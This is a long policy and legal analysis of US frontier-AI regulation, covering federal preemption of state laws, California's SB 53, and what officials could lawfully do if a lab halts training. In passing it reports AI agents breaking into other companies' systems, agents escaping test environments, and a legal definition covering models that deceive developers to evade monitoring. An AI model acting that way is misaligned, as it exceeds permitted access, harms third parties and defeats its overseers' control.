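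CAISI is better placed to tell the president how much of America's lead a halt would use up. By its estimate of an eight-month lead over DeepSeek, a two-week halt to all frontier progress would use up about a seventeenth of the lead. By DeepSeek's own benchmarks, it would use up almost a quarter. The May 2026 estimate counted only publicly released models. If a lab trained a stronger model and withheld it, the estimated American lead would shrink as China caught up, even though American researchers still had the better model.

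Londoño's warning gives a company in dispute with the administration some reason to tell the testers nothing, and the company has more reason now that the White House helps run the testing office.

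## The push to override state AI laws

Federal testing of AI models is voluntary for labs, but since 1 January 2026 California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Trump administration has worked against state AI laws since 2025, mostly without a federal statute that could replace them.

### What can displace a state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. Preemption requires a federal law, usually an act of Congress. Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject, or it can pass a law that conflicts with a state's so directly that nobody can obey both. A court may also conclude that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. An agency's regulation can preempt state law too, but only if Congress gave the agency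 the power to write it.

An executive order cannot override state laws by itself. Trump has tried to weaken them without Congress by telling the Justice Department to sue states, telling agencies to withhold grants where Congress left them a choice, asking a regulator to stretch a statute it already enforces, and lobbying state politicians. Even without a federal AI law, a court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, for example by unduly burdening trade between states.

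### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Inside Privacy explains that the Byrd Rule bars senators from using this procedure for provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a "temporary pause" that states would have to comply with to qualify for additional federal broadband funds. The money would come from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet networks.

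People disagreed about how much money was at stake. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) says the final condition applied to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding. An even split would have given each state $10 million, which a large state could have turned down to keep its laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, believed the bill held $42 billion hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. If she was right, few states could have refused the money.

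Opposition within Cruz's own party defeated his version, which the Senate's parliamentarian had accepted under the Byrd Rule. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their states had valuable AI laws and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Sacks, Kratsios and companies including Microsoft and Meta supported the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

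Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a weaker version of the moratorium and then backed out. She told MeriTalk that Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. On 1 July the Senate approved her amendment to remove the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

The vote count exaggerates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz voted to delete his own provision. Once the compromise fell through, its supporters had little reason to go on record for a losing measure. Still, almost no senator would vote to keep a provision that would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal rules.

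### Grants and the defense bill

Three weeks later the AI Action Plan advised agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funding. The plan did not list the laws that should count against a state, so agencies following the advice had to decide which states to penalize.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with a provision for the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this act every year, so members often attach measures that might not pass alone. On 25 November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general urged Congress to reject the provision (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They argued that AI poses serious risks, especially to children, and that states needed to be able to use existing laws and write new ones. Congress did not enact the provision, and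 Trump turned to an executive order.

### Executive Order 14365, section by section

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the premise that the United States is in an AI race and makes three complaints about state laws: fifty different sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for startups; some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into models; and some regulate beyond their borders. Section 2 repeats the goal of global AI dominance, to be pursued through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Sections 3 to 8 give the orders, and Section 9 contains the usual legal disclaimers.

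| Section | Who must act | What they must do | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | The Justice Department joined the fight over Colorado's AI Act |
| 4 | Commerce secretary | List "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 | No list announced by late April |
| 5 | Commerce secretary, all agencies | Deny some broadband money to listed states; consider conditions on other grants | The broadband ban depends on the list |
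| 6 | Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | Its deadline runs from the list's publication |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission | Explain by 11 March when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws | Draft issued for comment on 1 July |
| 8 | White House advisers | Propose a preemption law to Congress | Framework published on 20 March |

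The law firm Taft notes in *Executive Order 14365* that the order overturns no state law. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

Section 4 matters most to frontier labs. The commerce secretary's list must at least include state laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and those that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California's frontier law compels disclosure but doesn't regulate what models tell their users. An official who wanted to list it would have to argue that the First Amendment gives companies a right to keep their safety plans private.

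The broadband penalty in section 5 covers only "non-deployment funds", the part of a state's allocation that doesn't go to building networks, and only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That qualification is necessary because Congress wrote the program's rules, which limit the conditions an agency can add. For other grants, agencies may consider asking a state not to pass conflicting AI laws. If the state already has such laws, they may consider asking it to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while the grant lasts, but it wouldn't have to repeal them.

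Section 7 relies on the theory that the Federal Trade Commission Act overrides any state law that makes a company change a model's truthful answers, because such a law requires the deception the act forbids. The theory works only if the state law makes the answers false. The order cites Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as an example, but claims only that it "may" have that effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft that treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even if the theory succeeded, it would be of little use against a law that requires a lab to report accidents.

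Under Section 8, the proposal to Congress must not preempt lawful state rules on child safety, on computing and data-center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limit only the proposal, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law, and the commerce secretary could still put one on his list.

### Lawsuits, and a letter to Utah

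Colorado was the first state to face the federal government in court over its AI law. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notice to consumers, which EPIC criticized for removing "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have pushed the state to replace the law, but the timing doesn't prove it.

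xAI had already sued California over a different law, which makes developers of generative AI reveal the contents of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of it as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The case is on appeal, and the Open Markets Institute, which opposes monopolies, expects the result to affect AI transparency laws across the country. A win for xAI would encourage challenges to frontier safety laws. California's frontier law would be harder to attack on this ground, since it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

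The administration's clearest success in a statehouse came through a letter opposing Utah's HB 286. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google sales manager, had proposed the bill, which would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 a White House office told the state senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", even though the bill also required child protection plans for some chatbots. HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

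Lobbying can fail when politicians don't need the lobbyist's support. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, and Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed it even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked him to veto it.

In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which absorbs its "prior AI Task Force". The duties listed in MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* include coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and advising on how to prosecute its misuse, but not suing states. If the absorbed body is the one Trump created in 2025 solely to challenge state laws, its staff now have many other duties.

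### Congress after the November elections

Preemption bills in 2026 included a federal standard. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year bar, predicting that the tech industry would use it in court against other state measures.

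The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden used, and would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said it targets only a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that use AI.

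Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would reverse the bill's effect on states with stricter laws. Under "floor preemption", the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when a lab uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

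The elections probably ended any chance of a bill that simply suspends state laws, but they did not give Democrats the votes to pass a strong federal one instead. Even with every Democrat's support, Trahan's version would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. State laws will therefore probably remain the main binding rules on frontier labs for some time. There may soon be more of them, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

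### What the states require of frontier labs

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The law's heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

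A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The framework must also cover risks from models a lab uses only internally.

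Other duties follow from particular events:

- When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on it. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments.
- Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

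SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass a test, and no state official can use it to stop a training run. Before passing it, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

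The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Most of its categories require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lab whose agents broke into another company without injuring anyone could argue that it had nothing to report.

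New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The case for one rulebook, and against an empty one

Industry's main complaint is the number of state AI bills. CCIA counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It is also weak evidence against SB 53, because a few labs publishing safety plans should hardly affect how quickly hospitals or banks adopt AI.

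Matt Schruers, who runs the association, gave a better example at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Such rules are a real burden, especially for small firms, which may leave a state altogether. Frontier safety laws have not yet produced a conflict of this kind. A lab that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, if one is adopted.

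The patchwork argument becomes stronger if states go beyond disclosure. A lab can't train one model for California and another for Texas, so if a single large state required outside approval before training, it would in effect set the rule for the whole country, and voters elsewhere would have no say. Trump's complaint about states regulating beyond their borders has some force in that case.

Defenders of state authority partly agree. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The governors want Washington to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern how people use AI in fields the states already regulate.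 That division would make frontier models a federal responsibility.

The dispute is then about what should happen until Congress acts. A moratorium, a successful lawsuit or a grant condition would suspend state rules immediately, while a federal replacement might take years or never come. Blackburn raised this objection in 2025. Fiefia made a related point about the proposed three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Attaching preemption to a working federal standard, as the FRONTIER Act does, avoids much of that problem, though the standard can still go out of date while states cannot add to it.

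Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, after which differences between states would matter less. A floor like Trahan's comes close to that but gives industry less uniformity than it wants. Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective, which isn't always obvious, since one state might require faster reports but of fewer kinds of incident.

### A broken promise to pause

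Suppose a lab with $2 billion in revenue publishes a framework under SB 53. The lab promises that if a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, it will pause that model's training until an outside expert approves the safeguards. On 1 March, the lab's tests show that a model can do this. A rival is about to release a new model, so the lab keeps training for six more weeks, then announces that it has followed its framework throughout.

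SB 53 required the lab's framework to describe how the lab assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which it could have done without promising to pause training. But once the lab published that promise, it had to comply, so continuing to train was a violation even if nothing went wrong. The announcement was probably a second violation, because the law forbids materially false statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general enforces the penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum penalty for two violations would be $2 million, or 0.1 percent of the lab's revenue.

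The lab could also easily have rewritten its framework on 1 March, dropped the pause and kept training. SB 53 would then have required it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law requires a lab to keep its current promises but lets it change them.

Enforcement depends on the attorney general finding out that a lab broke its pause. A broken pause is not in itself a critical safety incident, so the lab wouldn't have to report it. The attorney general might learn of it from an employee, whom the law protects from retaliation, or from the report the lab publishes when it releases the model.

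| Who could act | With SB 53 in force | If Congress displaced SB 53 but kept general state laws |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Yes, for the breach itself | No |
| California's attorney general, under general laws | Yes, if he can show deception, unfairness or public danger | Same |
| Other states' attorneys general | Yes, under their own consumer laws | Same |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, if the promise deceived consumers | Same |
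| A federal enforcer of a new AI law | None exists | Only if Congress requires labs to keep such promises |

Under SB 53, the state needs to show what the lab promised and what it did. Under a consumer law, it usually has to show that the promise was likely to mislead people in a way that mattered to them, and few customers choose a chatbot because of its maker's policy on pausing. Federal officials could also decline to act. Unlike state attorneys general, they work for the president, and an administration that wants faster development has little reason to punish a lab for training too much.

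The FRONTIER Act as introduced might not fit the table's last column, because it bars "new" state obligations and a court could decide that SB 53, which is already law, is not new. Under Trahan's floor, SB 53 would survive wherever it was more protective than the federal law. A moratorium like the 2025 one, if it applied to SB 53, would have left no specific duty in federal or state law to keep the promise.

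Real cases suggest that much of the enforcement against AI labs already happens under general laws. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than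 $1 million. The company's spokesman objected that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has tested these allegations, but if true, they show that an attorney general with subpoena power can still struggle to learn what happened inside a lab.

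Officials from both parties have brought such suits. Florida's attorney general, a Republican, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June under the state's deceptive-practices law, with counts including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Congress could override every state frontier safety law without blocking cases like these.

SB 53 may discourage labs from making the commitments it enforces. A lab that clearly commits to a pause takes on a legal risk that a lab with a vague framework avoids, so a cautious lawyer would advise vague wording. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause. The change is consistent with this effect, but Semafor attributes it to competition, and there is no evidence that the law played a part.

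## How the policy's texts and legal powers would apply to a lab that halts

California can fine a lab that promises to pause and then keeps training. No federal law covers a lab that pauses when the government wants it to continue. Officials would have to judge the halt by the general aims of the dominance policy and act through powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

The policy does not require labs to keep working. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14179; Trump, 2025) instructs officials and agencies, so a lab that stops training does not violate it. The order ends with the standard disclaimer that it creates no right enforceable against the government, which means a rival or investor who thinks the halt harms American dominance can't use it to make officials act. But officials must pursue that dominance, and a halt that seems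 to threaten it becomes their concern.

### What officials had said about pausing

Three months after his Paris speech, Vance discussed a pause in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, a New York Times podcast recorded in Rome (Douthat, 2025). Douthat asked him whether the US government would be capable of taking a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. "If we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause," he asked, referring to China, and he worried that Americans would then be "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

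Vance took the danger seriously. He told Douthat that he had read the paper of an earlier guest who predicted imminent disaster from AI, and that "we could wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity". He also thought the American government was poorly equipped to give moral leadership on AI and hoped that Pope Leo XIV would provide some. His only stated objection to a pause was that China might not pause too, so it would no longer apply if China did and the United States could verify it.

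Douthat had asked about a pause by the government, and Vance's "we" meant the country. Vance's objection applies to a single lab's halt only if that lab is so far ahead that the country effectively stops with it, or if the other American labs stop too.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks wasn't discussing a pause, but a lab that explained a halt in Clark's terms could expect the same accusation.

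### Four readings of a halt

Officials could treat a halt as a private business decision. The AI Action Plan leaves decisions about releasing models to their developers. Thayer (2026), who sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic, still wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He made an exception for a "mission-critical" supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. An official who took this view of a halt would do nothing unless the government depended on the lab.

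Officials could also see the halt as a sensible security fix, since national security is one of the dominance policy's stated purposes. A lab that stops because spies have reached its model weights, or because its AI agents have broken into someone else's computers, is dealing with a problem the administration already recognizes. Officials would want to know what went wrong and whether other labs had the same fault, and they might offer help from the government's testers.

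A more suspicious official would see the halt as a bid for rules that favor incumbents, which Vance and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission have both warned about. On this view, the halt is publicity meant to persuade Congress that the technology is too dangerous for newcomers.

A weakness of this theory is that halting is an expensive way to advertise for regulation. A company can send Congress a letter for almost nothing, whereas a lab that stops training leaves its chips idle and delays its next product. A company willing to spend that much probably believes some of what it says. But a lab whose model was already behind schedule loses little by announcing that it has held the model back for safety, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety was the real reason. The kind of rule the lab wants also matters. A freeze on everyone's training would preserve the lead of a lab that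 was ahead, and would stop a lab that had already paused from falling further behind. A rule requiring every lab to report break-ins would not give a lab either advantage.

The harshest reading is that a halt helps China. This follows from the premise that the US is racing China on AI, and Vance's answer to Douthat is a mild version of it. An official who accepted this reading would look for ways to get the lab working again, or to move its chips, contracts and staff to a company that would continue the work.

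These readings can coexist in one administration. The commerce secretary's testers could treat a halt as a useful warning while the Pentagon treats it as desertion. The lab can influence which view prevails, because several features of a halt favor one reading over another.

| Feature of the halt | Reading it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One lab acts alone | Private decision | Other American labs carry on |
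| Several labs act together | Gift to China, or bid for rules | No American lab takes up the work, and the labs may look like a cartel |
| Short, with an end date | Private decision or security fix | It resembles an ordinary delay |
| Open-ended | Gift to China | Nobody can say how much of the lead it will cost |
| A specific fault | Security fix | Testers may be able to confirm the fault and its repair |
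| A general fear of advanced AI | Gift to China, or bid for rules | No repair would end the halt |
| The lab asks for regulation | Bid for rules | Its rivals would bear the cost too |
| Government customers lose service | Gift to China | The military may be left without a tool it uses |

Some of these matter more in combination. An open-ended halt by one lab does little harm to the country if another American lab is just as good, while even a short halt by all of them stops American progress while it lasts. A coordinated slowdown that included Chinese labs would address Vance's question to Douthat, although someone would have to verify it.

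Asking for regulation hurts a lab's chances of a favorable reading the most, because it can bring suspicion on the lab even when its fault is well documented. But labs often have a good reason to ask. If one lab's agents escaped from a test environment, its rivals' agents may do the same, and the lab can't fix that by pausing alone. A lab could reduce the suspicion by giving federal testers the evidence before it publishes any proposal, and by supporting rules that exempt small companies.

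Losing government customers is different because it gives officials their own grievance and makes most of their legal powers relevant.

### The powers officials have tried

The Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of which powers officials choose to use. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. He applied the label but didn't use the Act. Trump told every agency to stop using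 Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during a six-month transition. Hegseth banned military contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic, and the department canceled its contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and that the label exceeded Hegseth's authority under the statute he had cited. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld a parallel label under another statute by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged it to refuse, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit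 Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably hear it, because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

Anthropic had limited how a customer could use a finished model, but had not stopped work on a model. Neither court decided what officials may do about a halt, so applying these rulings to a halt requires inference.

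### Contracts

The government can respond to a halt by buying from another supplier. An agency can normally end a federal contract for its own convenience if it pays for work already done. If a supplier fails to deliver, the agency can end the contract for default and may charge the supplier the extra cost of buying from someone else. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own lawyer pointed to this ordinary remedy, arguing that the government can just not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

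A pause in training would rarely break a contract, because agencies mostly buy access to models that already exist. A lab would be in breach if it had promised a particular model by a particular date and the pause made it miss that date. Withholding a release would also rarely break a contract, unless an agency had paid for early access.

Whether a halt interrupts an agency's work depends on where the model runs. Judge Lin found that the versions of Claude installed on the Pentagon's systems are static, and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut them down. Those copies would therefore keep working if Anthropic stopped training. An agency that uses a lab's ordinary commercial service, which runs on machines the lab controls, could lose access as soon as the lab withdrew the model.

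An agency worried about a halt could write a contract that requires several months' notice before a lab withdraws a model, or a copy on government machines that stays available during a halt. So far the Pentagon's main demand has been about how it can use models. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". That clause stops a lab from restricting the military's lawful uses of a model, but it doesn't require the lab to build new models.

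### The supply-chain label

Hegseth's two labels rested on different statutes that describe the danger in similar terms. Judge Lin considered section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about attacks through a globalized supply chain. It covers purchases for sensitive military systems. Before using it, the secretary must consult procurement officials, put in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Lin found nothing in it that lets a secretary bar a company from other agencies or make every military contractor drop it.

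The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic argued that those words describe spies and saboteurs, but the majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

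On this reading, a lab's good reasons for halting don't count. But the statute still requires that someone manipulate a product to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its operation. A lab that stops training an unfinished model or withholds a finished one hasn't altered anything the government uses. Calling it a supply-chain risk would stretch even the majority's definition.

Withdrawing a model that agencies already use fits much better, because the lab controls the service and declines to grant access to it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) treats as an open question whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying its bills would now be a supply-chain risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes the act as becoming a tool against domestic suppliers whose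 restrictions conflict with what the government needs.

The majority accepted modest evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations and cost lives. In the same dispute, Judge Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. If refusals that a company later fixed can support the label, a week without service during a war probably could too.

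The act's procedural requirements gave Anthropic little protection in Washington, where the court's majority treated the Pentagon's failure to follow them as harmless and accepted that the secretary had no reasonable alternative to acting at once. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress had aimed the act at "nefarious actors". If the full court adopts her view, the act will not apply to a lab that halts openly and explains why.

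The label also removes a supplier without compelling anyone to supply anything. If a lab's halt had already deprived the military of a model, the label would only forbid the military to use it. The label can still do financial harm, and Anthropic told the court that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It therefore works better as a threat before a halt than as a remedy afterwards, and only against a lab with government business to lose.

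A lab's statements when it halts may also matter. The D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI safety, while Judge Lin held that he was punishing it for criticism. Both courts accepted that the company's speech had constitutional protection. A company's warnings can still be used against it. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned group cited Anthropic's statements about the threats from frontier models when it urged the full court not to rehear the case.

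### Could the Defense Production Act compel training?

The DPA is the only one of these powers that lets the government order a company to do something. The president can require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them ahead of its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Hegseth threatened to use the act to obtain a service that Anthropic already sold, on terms it had refused.

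Even that use is legally doubtful. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or orders an item it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a version of Claude without usage limits. The government could have replied that the product was the same and only the license differed. Hegseth chose the supply-chain label instead, so no court had to decide the question.

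Compelling a lab to resume a training run would be harder still. The lab has never sold the unfinished model, so it could reject the order as one for an item it doesn't supply. Officials might try to order the training itself as a service, which would be more plausible if the lab already trained custom models for customers. They would also have to specify the work, which is harder than stating the size and delivery date of artillery shells. Training a frontier model involves thousands of decisions by the people running it, and a judge would struggle to tell reluctance from real difficulty.

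The penalties are also weak for companies of this size. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Prison would worry executives far more than the fine, and a court could also order compliance. Ordering a lab to build a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous would still be awkward for the government. The DPA protects companies from damages for complying with an order, so the lab would have a defense if the model caused harm.

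The act would probably be more useful for responding to a halt than for reversing it. The president could use its information powers to find out why a lab had stopped. He could also try to allocate the lab's idle chips to another lab or to the military. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he would first have to find that it is scarce and critical to national defense, and that he can't otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the market. That finding would be easier to defend for advanced chips than for most goods. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

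### When labs agree to slow down

Antitrust law rarely restricts a lab that halts alone, because a company may generally decide for itself how much to produce. Several labs may also halt at about the same time without breaking the law, provided each decides independently. An agreement among labs to halt would be riskier, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn competitors' agreements to limit output without examining their effects at length.

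A safety motive probably wouldn't make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Labs that agreed not to train models above a certain size would be making a similar argument if they cited safety. They would have a better case for sharing test methods or accident reports, since neither limits what any lab can build.

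A public announcement can also create antitrust risk if a lab makes its pause conditional on its rivals' actions rather than deciding alone. "We will pause if our two main rivals do" sounds like an offer, and the Federal Trade Commission has pursued companies for inviting competitors to collude even when nobody accepted. Asking the government to slow everyone down is much safer, because courts since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) have protected companies that jointly lobby for a law, even if they want it in order to hurt competitors. Competition law may therefore give the most protection to the kind of halt that officials would most readily call an attempt to win regulation.

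The Justice Department could reassure labs by stating in a published letter that it doesn't intend to challenge their plan. The letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. It would not necessarily bind a later administration either, and prosecutors can bring criminal cases up to five years after the offense. The maximum criminal penalties include a $100 million fine for a company and ten years in prison for an individual.

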